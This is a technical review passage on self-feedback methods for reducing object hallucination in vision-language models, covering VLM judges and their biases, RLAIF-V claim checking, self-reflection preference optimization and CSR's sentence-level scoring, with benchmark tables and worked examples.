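| MMHal-Bench score | 2.04 | 2.12 | 2.30 |
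| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 63.4 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Critic's agreement with people | | 78.2% | 89.8% |

The agreement figures come from 500 pairs of answers that the researchers judged themselves. GPT-4V, given the full critic prompt, agreed with them on 95.6% of the pairs. The researchers preferred the second answer in 317 pairs, so a critic that always chose the second would have agreed with them 63% of the time. Compared with that baseline, 78.2% is less impressive than it looks, but 89.8% is still a good result.

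Oddly, the weaker critic still achieved almost the whole reduction in CHAIR_S (9.3 of the 9.9 points). Part of the benefit may not depend on the critic's skill. Wang and colleagues suggest that random sampling makes hallucination more likely. If so, even a rule that always preferred the greedy answer could help, but they didn't test one. They also didn't test the critic without the reference answer, so the 89.8% is not evidence that LLaVA-1.5 can rank two descriptions from the image alone.

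The critic's written reasons aren't very reliable either. In an example about a fruit market, the critic without criteria faults the first answer for mentioning a cell phone and a backpack and calls the second more accurate, but then chooses the first. With criteria, it chooses the second, which Wang and colleagues count as correct. But with or without criteria, the critic wrongly claims that the reference contains no backpack, and both answers mention one.

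### Several errors, one verdict

A long description can contain several errors, and a judge has to find them in both answers and weigh them against each other before choosing one. Yu and colleagues add that the structure of a full answer makes the incorrect parts harder to spot.

A rough calculation shows how much information gets lost. Suppose one description contains one invented object and the other contains two. Suppose also that the model notices each invented object with a probability of 38%, the rate implied by Chen and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5 with direct questions, and never raises a false alarm. It then finds more errors in the worse description 44% of the time and more in the better one 15% of the time. It finds equally many in both a little over two fifths of the time. If it must still pick a winner in those cases, its choice will depend on something other than the errors.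 The 38% rate is probably too high for a judge that reads whole answers, because nobody points it to the objects in question.

Yu and colleagues measured how much worse training works when the labeler scores whole answers instead of checking them claim by claim. They changed only the scoring method. In the whole-answer version, the labeler gave each answer one point if it mentioned no absent objects, one if its attributes and positions matched the image, and one if its relations did. A second prompt graded helpfulness on a similar scale.

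| Labeling method | Agreement with people | Responses with an invented object after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, 34B labeler | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| Claim by claim, 34B labeler | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| Claim by claim, 12B labeler | 90.0% | 33.0% |

The last column shows results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on Object HalBench, where the untrained model scores 54.5%. Training on whole-answer labels therefore barely improved the score, and a 12B model that checked claims was a much better labeler than a 34B model that graded whole answers. The points scale may be part of the reason. If the labeler applies it strictly, an answer with one invented object and an answer with five each lose one point.

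This was not self-feedback, since the 34B labeler was the larger LLaVA-NeXT. A 7B model that judged its own answers would probably do no better. The agreement figures are also more lenient than they appear. Yu and colleagues counted a pair as correct if people found the preferred answer at least as good as the rejected one, so ties counted as agreement. If a share $t$ of the pairs are ties, a labeler that tosses a coin reaches

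$$t + \frac{1-t}{2}$$

The whole-answer labels may have been no better than chance. If one in every three pairs were a tie, chance agreement would be 66.7%. The paper doesn't report the share of ties or the number of pairs, and both agreement figures for the 34B labeler could come from as few as 30 pairs.

Labels like that would explain why training had so little effect. Let $g$ be the direction in which the first DPO update moves the model when a label is correct. A wrong label moves it by the same amount the opposite way. If the labeler is right with probability $p$ on pairs that aren't ties, the average movement is

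$$p\,g - (1-p)\,g = (2p-1)\,g$$

At $p = 0.5$ the updates cancel out.

The same reasoning makes Zhou and colleagues' baseline harder to interpret. Random verdicts could not have halved CHAIR_S, so their 7B judge must have had some consistent preference. It may have preferred accurate answers, or answers that were more general or mentioned fewer objects. The second kind of preference would also lower CHAIR_S, and it would better fit the drop on LLaVA-in-the-Wild. The experiment can't separate these explanations because nobody compared the judge's verdicts with human ones.

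### What else decides the verdict

A model's choice between two answers may depend on the order in which it sees them. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of VLM judges across languages, measures this position bias as the difference in a judge's accuracy between the two orders of the same pair. In *Judging the Judges* (2025), a test of small open models on questions about charts, a 7B version of LLaVA-NeXT was very biased by both position and length, while Qwen2-VL 7B was the least biased by either. LLaVA-Critic 7B, a model trained to judge, was the most accurate of the group but also the most biased toward long answers.

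Position bias does limited harm if the order of the answers is random, because the errors don't consistently favor one kind of answer and mostly just waste pairs. It does more harm if, for example, the greedy answer always comes first, because the bias then becomes a preference for one way of writing. The usual precaution is to ask twice, with the order reversed the second time, and keep only consistent verdicts. Training can also reduce the bias. *VisionQ* (2026) trained a small judge, Gemma-4-E4B, to compare the outputs of computer vision methods, using DPO on pairs that covered every rotation of the answer options. This raised accuracy by 10.6 points and reduced the judge's bias toward the last option.

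A preference for style or detail is more damaging than position bias because it favors the same kind of answer every time, and training then reinforces that preference. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested how much VLM judges rely on the image in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*. They showed each judge a question and two answers from different models, then compared its choice with a human's.

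| Judge | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy without the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 56.2% | 53.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 65.4% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 64.9% |
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 65.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The image hardly affected the choices of any of these judges, including the 34B model from the family Yu and colleagues used as a labeler.

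Zou and colleagues found that the judges mostly favored the more informative answer, the one that went further beyond a minimal reply. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when they also preferred that answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Length explains part of this gap, which was still 44.6 points among answers of similar length.

In one example, a model judged answers to a question about the name of a park, but the name wasn't visible in the photograph. The model chose an answer with an invented name, supposedly inscribed on a bench. When asked the question directly, the same model correctly replied that the image didn't reveal the name. A model that can check an image when answering a question directly can thus fail to do so when comparing answers.

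These percentages probably overstate the problem for self-feedback. Zou and colleagues followed standard judging criteria, which include depth and level of detail, whereas Zhou and colleagues' prompt mentions only errors and closeness to the image. Two answers from one model also tend to differ less in style than answers from two models.

### Do models favor their own writing?

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 VLMs write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images and score all the captions, including their own. A model may score its own caption highly because of bias or because the caption is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two in text models by comparing the judge's scores with trusted outside judgments. Koyama and colleagues instead adjusted for how high each judge's scores were in general and how well each model's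 captions scored overall. All 12 models, including LLaVA-1.5 13B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still favored their own captions. Gemini gave full marks to one of its own captions that mistook wood for beehives and added a beekeeper who wasn't in the image.

A model's preference for its own writing can't favor either answer when it wrote both, but the suspected cause of that preference could. Koyama and colleagues hypothesize that judges overrate text to which they assign a high probability. If so, a model comparing two of its own descriptions would lean toward the more typical one, even if the typical detail, such as a fork beside a plate of broccoli, is invented. Their experiment doesn't test this, since no model had to choose between two of its own captions for the same image.

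The closest direct evidence comes from mathematics work on Qwen2.5-VL and related models, which often did worse when they picked the best of four of their own solutions than when they gave a single answer. Choosing between descriptions is a different task, which the 2026 studies of judges did not test.

Zou and colleagues tried two ways of making a judge use what it can see. In the first, the judge answers the question itself and then compares both candidates with its own answer, much as SIMA's critic does with the dataset's reference. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 66.5% to 65.1% and LLaVA-1.5 13B's from 56.2% to 53.3%, because judges now rejected correct details that their own answer omitted. In the second, the judge corrects both candidates against the image, merges them into one text and compares each candidate with that text. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8%, but LLaVA-1.5 13B's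 rose only to 59.5%. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker model's visual perception, since a judge can't correct errors it can't see.

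## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one

Small models are usually poor at comparing two whole descriptions. In RLAIF-V, Yu and colleagues avoid this comparison by having the labeler answer only yes/no questions about single claims. A program then counts the answers and picks the better description. RLAIF-V trains with DPO, although its name refers to reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

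### One image through the whole procedure

In this example, a photograph shows a red bicycle leaning against a green bench. A dog lies in the shade under the bench, and there are no people. The prompt asks for a detailed description.

First, the model under training writes several answers. The image, prompt and sampling settings stay the same, and only the random seed changes. Suppose two of the answers are:

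- **Answer A:** "A red bicycle leans against a green bench. A dog is lying under the bench. The scene feels peaceful."
- **Answer B:** "A red bicycle leans against a green bench. A man is sitting on the bench with a backpack beside him."

Next, a text-only language model splits each answer into atomic claims, which are short factual statements that make sense on their own. The model is instructed to leave out opinions, such as "The scene feels peaceful." It then turns each claim into a yes/no question without adding content.

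The labeler VLM receives the image and one question at a time. It doesn't have to generate an explanation. The program reads from its output the probability $p_{yes}$ that it answers "Yes" or "yes" and the probability $p_{no}$ that it answers "No" or "no". A claim counts as rejected if $p_{no} > p_{yes}$. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question | Answer | True? | $p_{yes}$ | $p_{no}$ | Outcome |
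|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the bicycle red? | A and B | Yes | 0.96 | 0.03 | Accepted |
| Is the bicycle leaning against a bench? | A and B | Yes | 0.91 | 0.07 | Accepted |
| Is the bench green? | A and B | Yes | 0.88 | 0.10 | Accepted |
| Is a dog lying under the bench? | A | Yes | 0.57 | 0.41 | Accepted |
| Is a man sitting on the bench? | B | No | 0.21 | 0.77 | Rejected |
| Is there a backpack on the bench? | B | No | 0.62 | 0.36 | Accepted |

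The score of an answer is the number of rejected claims with a minus sign:

$$S = -n_{rej}$$

Answer A scores 0 and answer B scores −1, so A becomes the preferred answer. The labeler missed the backpack, but the ranking is still right.

Answers with equal scores don't form a pair. If the labeler had wrongly rejected the half-hidden dog, both answers would have scored −1 and the comparison would have been dropped. If it had also accepted the man, B would have won. The count doesn't reflect the labeler's confidence, so a narrow "no" lowers an answer's score as much as a certain one.

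The program filters out pairs whose preferred answer is too short, then draws at most two pairs per prompt from those with different scores. DPO then trains the model on these pairs. In the example, both answers begin with the same sentence. Its words have the same probability in both answers, so they cancel in the DPO loss, and the update acts only on what follows. Training makes the dog more probable relative to the man and the backpack, even though the labeler had accepted the backpack.

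Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. The images included everyday photographs, film stills and landmarks, and some of the questions required reading text. Each prompt yielded at most two pairs, so a round produced at most 8,000. For a 12B model, collecting the data took 50 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, and training took 8 hours.

### How often the count picks the right answer

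The earlier calculation for whole-answer judges also gives an estimate for RLAIF-V. If one description has one invented object, the other has two, and each object has a 38% chance of being noticed, then fewer are noticed in the better description 44% of the time and in the worse one 15% of the time. When the counts are equal, a whole-answer judge has to guess, whereas RLAIF-V discards the pair. Of the remaining pairs, about 75% (44 out of 59) are labeled correctly.

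A newer measurement suggests a detection rate above 38%. In *CLOSE*, Wang and Lai (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B about every object in their own captions, real or invented. The models rejected 44% to 62% of the objects they had invented. At those rates, 77% to 86% of the labels in the example would be right. The true shares are probably lower, because the calculation assumes the labeler never rejects a true claim.

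Labels of this quality are good enough to train on. With 75% of labels correct, the average first DPO update is half as large as with perfect labels, but it points in the right direction. Errors that the labeler makes consistently are a more serious problem. If a model reports a potted plant in every dim corner and confirms it every time, adding more pairs won't average out the error.

Wang and Lai's results also suggest that counting rejections wastes information. The AUROC of $p_{yes}$, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real object gets a higher value than a randomly chosen invented one, was between 0.90 and 0.95, where 0.5 would be guessing. But the values differ greatly in scale between models. The most doubtful 35% of LLaVA-1.5's mentions are those with a $p_{yes}$ below 0.75, while for Qwen3-VL the cutoff is 0.9999. An object that Qwen3-VL affirms with a probability of 0.999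 is therefore among its more doubtful ones, but RLAIF-V's rule would count it as accepted. A better threshold would only partly help, since many of the invented objects that the models affirm have probabilities in the same range as real ones.

Neither method shows the labeler the full answer alongside the question, but this seems to matter little. When Wang and Lai added the caption to the question, AUROC fell by 0.006 to 0.027.

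### OmniLMM 12B as its own labeler

In the main self-feedback experiment, OmniLMM, a model from early 2024, both wrote the answers and checked the claims. The only outside help with the labels came from the text model that split the answers into claims. The table shows the results after four rounds, with GPT-4V for comparison.

| Measure | OmniLMM before | OmniLMM after | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
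| Object HalBench, responses with an invented object | 19.4% | 4.5% | 13.6% |
| Object HalBench, invented share of mentioned objects | 10.9% | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| MHumanEval, responses with any hallucination | 52.7% | 35.6% | 45.9% |
| MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination | 36.5% | 32.3% | 28.1% |
| AMBER, accuracy on yes/no questions | 86.5% | 88.0% | 83.4% |
| MMStar | 39.7 | 40.9 | 50.4 |

The human-judged result is the most persuasive. On MHumanEval's 146 samples, the number of responses with a hallucination fell from 77 to 52, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The change on MMHal-Bench is four answers out of 96 and could easily be noise. Results on MMStar, a 1,500-question test of general ability, show no sign that the model lost other skills.

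Object errors fell by 77%, but human-judged hallucination fell by only 32%, and more than a third of the responses still contained a hallucination. This is roughly what one would expect from the labels, because human judges also count wrong colors, numbers and positions, and in the hand check, LLaVA models' short answers were less reliable about attributes and relations than about whether objects exist.

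Accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions rose by only 1.5 percentage points, while descriptions improved a great deal. This suggests that the gain came mostly from OmniLMM learning to write descriptions that would pass its existing checks, and that it learned little about checking images.

Yu and colleagues also built a benchmark, RefoMB, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answer with GPT-4V's, using a detailed written description of each image that people have corrected. GPT-4V's own score is 50% by definition. On the 261 test questions, training raised OmniLMM's win rate for trustworthiness from 45.4% to 54.8%, which means it invented slightly less than GPT-4V. Its overall win rate, which also takes helpfulness into account, rose from 16.5% to 25.9%, but its answers were still usually less useful than GPT-4V's.

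The improvement was also uneven. The trustworthiness win rate rose from 35.5% to 56.6% on the 38 questions about relations, but fell slightly, from 33.9% to 32.1%, on the 28 questions about reading text or formulas. These samples are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a model has to be able to read a sign to check what it has written about it.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2024, Yu and colleagues report different figures for the same experiment, with a fall from 12.2% to 3.3% on Object HalBench and from 50.7% to 29.5% on MHumanEval. The untrained model's scores also differ, so figures from the two versions aren't comparable. The relative drop in object errors is similar in both versions, but the relative drop in human-judged hallucination is larger in the first (42% against 32%).

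Newer models have since included claim checking in their training. *MiniCPM-V 4.5* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used it as one stage of training an 8B model and extended it to video. The finished model mentioned invented objects in 9.3% of its responses on Object HalBench, compared with 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B. These scores don't isolate the effect of claim checking, because they also reflect the rest of the training, and only MiniCPM-V wrote out its reasoning before answering.

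### Labels from a peer

LLaVA-1.5 7B is harder to improve through self-feedback because it is worse at checking claims. The 2024 version of the RLAIF-V paper compares three labelers for training it, each used in two ways. Before training, 53.6% of LLaVA-1.5's responses on Object HalBench mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, and it answered 73.5% of AMBER's yes/no questions correctly.

| Labeler | Method | Responses with an invented object | AMBER accuracy |
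|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (itself) | Whole answer | 48.4% | 54.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B (itself) | Claim by claim | 39.5% | 77.4% |
| OmniLMM 12B | Whole answer | 46.7% | 57.5% |
| OmniLMM 12B | Claim by claim | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Whole answer | 58.4% | 74.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | Claim by claim | 20.6% | 80.5% |

Whole-answer grades from the two smaller labelers reduced invented objects slightly but made the model much worse at answering yes/no questions. With claim checking, LLaVA-1.5 improved on both measures even when it labeled its own answers. A better labeler still gave better results. Compared with the untrained model, invented objects were 26% less common with LLaVA-1.5's own labels, 38% with OmniLMM's and 62% with LLaVA-NeXT's.

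OmniLMM, whose labels reached 90.0% agreement with people, is comparable to LLaVA-1.5 mainly in size. It hallucinated far less before any of this training, so some of its advantage as a labeler comes from being a moderately stronger model. However, it contributed only yes/no answers. LLaVA-1.5 wrote both descriptions in every pair, so it could not learn to copy OmniLMM's style.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether self-labeled data are useful to other models. They trained LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, MiniCPM-V and MiniCPM-V 2 on the pairs that OmniLMM had written and labeled in its first round. Hallucination fell in these models too, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM. These models started with more errors, so a larger drop doesn't mean that the data suited them better.

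This success is a little surprising, because pairs usually work better when the model being trained wrote both answers. One possible reason is that OmniLMM and LLaVA-1.5 have similar weaknesses. Their scores across the eight question types in MMHal-Bench correlate at 0.81, while the original LLaVA's scores are almost unrelated to those of LLaVA-1.5 (−0.08). These correlations are only weak evidence, because each model has just eight scores, each based on a dozen questions.

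Hernandez, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Vision and Language Models*, later trained three VLMs with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe and the same type of image encoder, but with different language models (Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B). Each VLM wrote 15 answers to every question. All three then graded each answer, whether their own or another model's, from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair, and every model trained on the pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

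After three rounds of about 300,000 examples each, the average score on 15 benchmarks rose from 48% to about 57%. For the Vicuna model, the four benchmarks whose training questions were in the training mix, without answers, gained 16.5 points on average, while the other eleven gained about 7. Accuracy on POPE rose only from 86.1% to 87.0%, and none of the 15 benchmarks measures hallucination in long descriptions. The experiment is evidence that peers can improve each other's question answering, but it provides little evidence about whether they can correct each other's descriptions.

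This feedback also differs from OmniLMM's yes/no answers because each model learns from text that its peers wrote. That difference seems to matter, since results were worse when one model wrote all the candidates and the panel only graded them than when all three models wrote answers. Leaving out each model's grades for its own answers made little difference. Hernandez and colleagues also added a fourth model with little or no training in reading text, and report that it learned the skill from the others. The peers therefore supplied an external signal, because they had knowledge that the fourth model lacked.

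### Using a model's contradictions as labels

Han and colleagues set out to remove the outside labeler. They describe RLAIF-V as relying on other models for its checks, which overlooks the runs in which OmniLMM and LLaVA-1.5 labeled their own answers. Their own method, self-reflection preference optimization (September 2025), also assumes that if a model describes a dining table and then denies that there is one, the contradiction probably indicates a hallucination.

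For descriptions, the method is simpler than RLAIF-V:

1. The model writes three detailed descriptions of each of 50,000 COCO images.
2. A program extracts the objects and inserts each into a fixed question, such as "Is there a knife in the image?"
3. The same model answers yes or no.
4. For any two descriptions, the one with fewer "no" answers becomes the preferred one. Ties drop out.

A short answer to an ordinary question about an image contains too few claims to check, so the model first writes a description relevant to the question and then answers with that description as context. GPT-4 extracts claims about attributes and relations from both texts and turns them into questions, but the model itself answers them. Only the final answer goes into the preference pair. Without the description, the trained model's F1 score on AMBER's yes/no questions fell to 72.3%, below the untrained model's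 77.7%.

Han and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B in a single round on 26,720 pairs of descriptions and 19,844 pairs of answers. They also applied the method to three newer models.

| Model | Object HalBench, responses with an invented object | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench, responses with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 53.6% → 4.7% | 36.4% → 10.3% | 51.0% → 44.8% |
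| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 17.3% → 4.9% | 49.5% → 32.4% | 43.8% → 36.5% |
| LLaVA-LLaMA3 8B | 12.1% → 7.7% | 30.3% → 23.5% | 49.0% → 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 15.1% → 11.5% | 26.6% → 25.2% | 39.6% → 36.5% |

Han and colleagues' result for LLaVA-1.5 on Object HalBench is better than the 10.5% that Yu and colleagues reached with a 34B labeler in four rounds, and far better than the 39.5% they got when LLaVA-1.5 labeled its own answers. The main reason may be that Han and colleagues check descriptions only by asking whether objects exist, which is all that Object HalBench scores. On MMHal-Bench, where GPT-4 judges all kinds of error, the improvement is just six answers out of 96, and RLAIF-V with the 34B labeler does better (32.3% against 44.8%).

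LLaVA-1.5 catches only about half of its invented objects when asked, yet training reduced the number of responses containing one by about nine tenths. This is partly because DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected description, including errors that the check missed, like the backpack. The model may also learn more generally to leave out objects that a scene merely suggests. AMBER's Cog score, which tracks such objects, fell from 4.2% to 0.5%. The share of real objects that the descriptions mentioned hardly changed for LLaVA-1.5 (51.4% to 50.2%), but it fell from 63.1% to 59.7% for LLaVA-NeXT.

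Han and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on each type of pair separately. In these tests, 29.4% of the untrained model's AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, which is lower than in their main results.

| Training pairs | AMBER descriptions with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| None | 29.4% |
| Descriptions, objects only | 12.5% |
| Descriptions, with attributes and relations as well | 15.2% |
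| Answers to questions only | 33.6% |
| Descriptions (objects only) and answers | 10.3% |

Checking more kinds of claims in the descriptions made the result worse. The labeler answers attribute and relation questions wrong more often, and each wrong answer can change which description is preferred. RLAIF-V checks every kind of claim, which may work better with a more accurate labeler.

*Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) also checks every kind of claim, but it splits a description into phrases and asks one question per phrase instead of one per claim. The model has to answer "no" if any object, quantity, attribute or spatial relation in the phrase is wrong. These verdicts then serve as training data for a separate reward model. This method needs fewer questions, but each verdict has to cover several possible errors, which is a smaller version of the problem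 with judging whole answers.

Training on contradictions can also distort the checker. After training, LLaVA-1.5 went from favoring "yes" to favoring "no" on AMBER's questions about contact between objects. It gave the right answer to 87% of the questions where "no" was correct, up from 60%. But only 55% of its "no" answers were right, down from 72%, and its overall accuracy fell from 73.9% to 64.5%. If this model labeled another round, it would reject many true claims about contact. LLaVA-NeXT didn't have this problem, and its accuracy on the same questions rose from 68.6% to 77.6%.

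The method also failed when the model couldn't make out the answer in the image, as with exact counts and small text. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a parking meter charges $4 an hour. The original LLaVA-1.5 gave the price as $4.20, while the trained model gave $7.23 and added that the meter's instructions displayed this figure.

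## Scoring each sentence while a description is written

Claim-by-claim checking starts once a description is complete, so the labeler can only choose among descriptions the model has already written. Two methods score each sentence as soon as the model writes it and use the scores to decide which partial descriptions to continue. Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR; Zhou et al., NeurIPS 2024) combines the model's own probabilities with a CLIP score for how well the sentence fits the image. In Online Self-Calibration (OSCAR; Chen et al., May 2026), the model checks each sentence itself, and a tree search takes into account how the description continues after it.

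### How CSR builds a preference pair

Ordinary beam search keeps several of the most probable partial texts at every token instead of only one. CSR does this with whole sentences:

1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence, each ending at a period. A penalty for similar wording keeps the candidates diverse, and a limit of 74 tokens keeps each one short enough for CLIP's text encoder.
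2. Every candidate gets a score $R(s)$.
3. The search keeps the $k$ best and the $k$ worst candidates, and the model continues from each of them.
4. When the descriptions are complete, a program adds up their sentence scores. The description with the highest total becomes the preferred answer, and the one with the lowest total becomes the rejected answer.

Keeping the worst candidates is meant to make the rejected answer worse than a random sample, while both answers still come from the model being trained.

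The score has two parts. The first, $R_T$, is the probability that the model gives to the sentence, which is a product over its tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$. The second, $R_I$, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's vector for the image, $F_I(x_v)$, and its vector for the sentence, $F_T(s)$, multiplied by 100 and cut off at zero:

$$R_T(s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(r_i \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}) \qquad R_I(s) = \max\bigl(100\cos(F_I(x_v), F_T(s)),\, 0\bigr)$$

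$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s), \qquad \lambda = 0.9$$

$R_T$ is weak self-feedback. It measures only how likely the model was to write the sentence, without comparing the sentence to the image, so a typical error can score well. LLaVA-1.5 already includes CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so $R_I$ adds an external signal.

### How much the model's own probability counts

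Under these formulas, $R_T$ barely matters. A probability can't exceed 1, so after weighting it adds at most 0.1 points per sentence, and in practice far less. For a 20-token sentence with an average token probability of 0.8, $R_T$ is $0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$, which contributes about 0.001 points. *Seeing is Believing* (Deng, Chen and Hooi, 2024) reports an average CLIP score of about 27 for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, which would contribute $0.9 \times 27 = 24.3$ points. The probability term could therefore change the order of two sentences only if their CLIP scores differed by less than 0.11, so CLIP would in effect determine the labels.

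In the final conference paper, Zhou and colleagues print the same formulas, but their results don't fit them. The preferred answers have an average reward of about 0.5, whereas the formulas should give a description of four typical sentences a score of nearly 100. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.9 also lowered CHAIR_S from 28.2% to 21.0%, although the formulas would rank most sentences almost identically at both settings. Both discrepancies suggest that the experiments used a different scale, perhaps without the factor of 100. A CLIP difference of one point would then shrink to 0.01, about as large as the probability of a typical sentence, and the choice of $\lambda$ would matter. It remains unclear how much the model's own probability contributed.

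Another problem is that adding up the sentence scores favors longer descriptions, since each extra sentence raises the total. On the printed scale, five sentences with a CLIP score of 25 each total 112.5 points, while four better sentences with a score of 29 each total 104.4. Deng and colleagues avoid this in a similar search by averaging the sentence scores.

They also tested whether CLIP scores or the models' own probabilities better detect sentences that mention an invented object, using descriptions of 1,000 COCO images by LLaVA-1.5 and two other VLMs. CLIP was generally better, especially for later sentences, where the models' probabilities were least informative. When they used LLaVA-1.5's own version of CLIP to choose sentences during writing, without any training, CHAIR_S fell from 44.7% to 32.8%. However, CLIP guidance worsened answers to questions about spatial relations, which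 they attribute to CLIP's poor handling of relations. CSR probably inherits this weakness.

### What the CSR theorem proves

Zhou and colleagues also prove that adding the image score can improve a self-rewarding model, but they use $\lambda$ inconsistently. In the reward formula, $\lambda$ is the weight of the image score, so $\lambda = 1$ would mean using CLIP alone. In the theory section, they repeat that formula but describe $\lambda = 1$ as the case without the image score, and in the proof $\lambda$ is the weight of the probability term. Here, $w$ is the weight of the image score and $1-w$ is the weight of the probability term.

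The proof replaces images, prompts and answers with vectors of real numbers. The correct answer is a linear function of the image $x_v$ and the prompt $x_t$ plus noise, $V_1^* x_v + V_2^* x_t + \epsilon$. The model's answers are normally distributed around its own linear function, $V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t$. The probability term becomes minus the squared distance from that center, and the image score becomes an inner product between the image and the answer. Maximizing the reward then gives the preferred answer

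$$y_w = V_1 x_v + V_2 x_t + c\,P x_v$$

where $P$ keeps the part of the image that carries information and $c$ grows with $w/(1-w)$. The image score thus adds image content to the answer the model would have given anyway.

The theorem needs three main assumptions:

- The correct answer depends much more on the image than on the prompt.
- The model's answer depends much more on the prompt than on the image. The proof covers the extreme case $V_1 = 0$, in which the model ignores the image completely.
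- Training can reproduce the preferred answers exactly.

Under these assumptions, the expected error after one round is lower for some positive $w$ than for $w = 0$. This error measures how poorly a linear predictor uses the model's answer to estimate a quantity determined by the correct answer.

This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. If a model ignores the image and the correct answer depends on it, almost any reward that adds image content will help. But LLaVA-1.5 does use the image, and real CLIP scores contain errors, which the proof avoids by assuming unlimited data for learning the embeddings. The theorem also doesn't show that a weight of 0.9 is better than any other, and it doesn't cover repeated rounds. It explains how an image score could help, but the evidence for CSR comes from the experiments.

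### Results for CSR

Zhou and colleagues trained both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 for three rounds. Training took about 3.5 hours for the 7B model and 5 hours for the 13B model on a single A100 GPU.

| Measure | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 48.8 | 21.0 | 48.3 | 28.0 |
| CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 14.9 | 6.0 | 14.1 | 7.3 |
| POPE accuracy | 85.9 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
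| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 63.4 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 33.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 68.8 |
| SEED-Bench | 58.6 | 60.3 | 61.6 | 62.9 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 75.1 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 54.1 | 53.6 | 56.8 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 62.3 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| MME, perception | 1,510.7 | 1,524.2 | 1,531.3 | 1,530.6 |
| MME, cognition | 348.2 | 367.9 | 295.4 | 303.9 |

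The last nine rows are tests of general ability. MM-Vet tests skills such as recognition, reading text and spatial awareness in combination. ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions, and VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. No score got worse except for a negligible drop in MME perception for the 13B model, so CSR reduced invented objects without reducing general ability.

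Some of this improvement does not depend on scoring sentences. In the baseline where LLaVA-1.5 picked the better of two complete answers, the 7B model reached 69.6 on ScienceQA and 53.9 on VizWiz, nearly as high as with CSR. Its CHAIR_S was 24.0%, three points higher than with CSR, a difference of 15 captions out of 500. CSR has a clearer advantage for the 13B model, where the baseline lowered CHAIR_S only to 37.0%. CSR also raised LLaVA-in-the-Wild scores at both sizes, whereas the baseline lowered them.

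Zhou and colleagues also applied CSR to Vila 7B, another open VLM, which already hallucinated less. CHAIR_S fell only from 31.0% to 28.0%, but MM-Vet rose from 34.9 to 39.8 and VizWiz from 57.8 to 62.7.

### Why look beyond the current sentence

CSR scores each sentence separately, but every sentence becomes part of the input for the next one. *Seeing Far and Clearly* (2025) distinguishes "snowball" hallucinations, which follow logically from an earlier error, from independent ones. For example, a model that invents a dining table may then invent chairs around it. Even a correct sentence can interfere with later ones. In an example from *Do More Details Always Introduce More Hallucinations in LVLM-based Image Captioning?* (2024), hiding the first sentence of a caption from the model changed a number it gave later.

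A sentence can therefore be accurate itself but make errors more likely in the sentences that follow. Suppose opening X contains an invented object 2% of the time, and each of the four sentences after it contains one 25% of the time. For opening Y, the figures are 5% and 10%. Scoring only the first sentence favors X, but the whole description is free of invented objects $0.98 \times 0.75^4 = 31\%$ of the time with X and $0.95 \times 0.90^4 = 62\%$ of the time with Y. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several openings, but it can still discard Y before the errors that follow X appear.

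Deng and colleagues found that later sentences contain more hallucinations in all three VLMs they studied. The rate still rose with position when they counted only the first error in each description, so earlier errors don't fully explain the increase. They suggest that models may pay less attention to the image as the text gets longer. If so, a better opening would solve only part of the problem. Openings like X could still contribute to the increase, though, because a true but suggestive sentence can also lead to a first error.

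### OSCAR's tree search

OSCAR uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node of the tree is a partial description, and each branch adds one sentence. The search repeats four phases.

Selection starts at the root, which holds only the image and prompt, and moves down the tree. At each node $s$ it follows the sentence $a$ with the highest value of

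$$Q(s,a) + c\, p(a \mid s)\, \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

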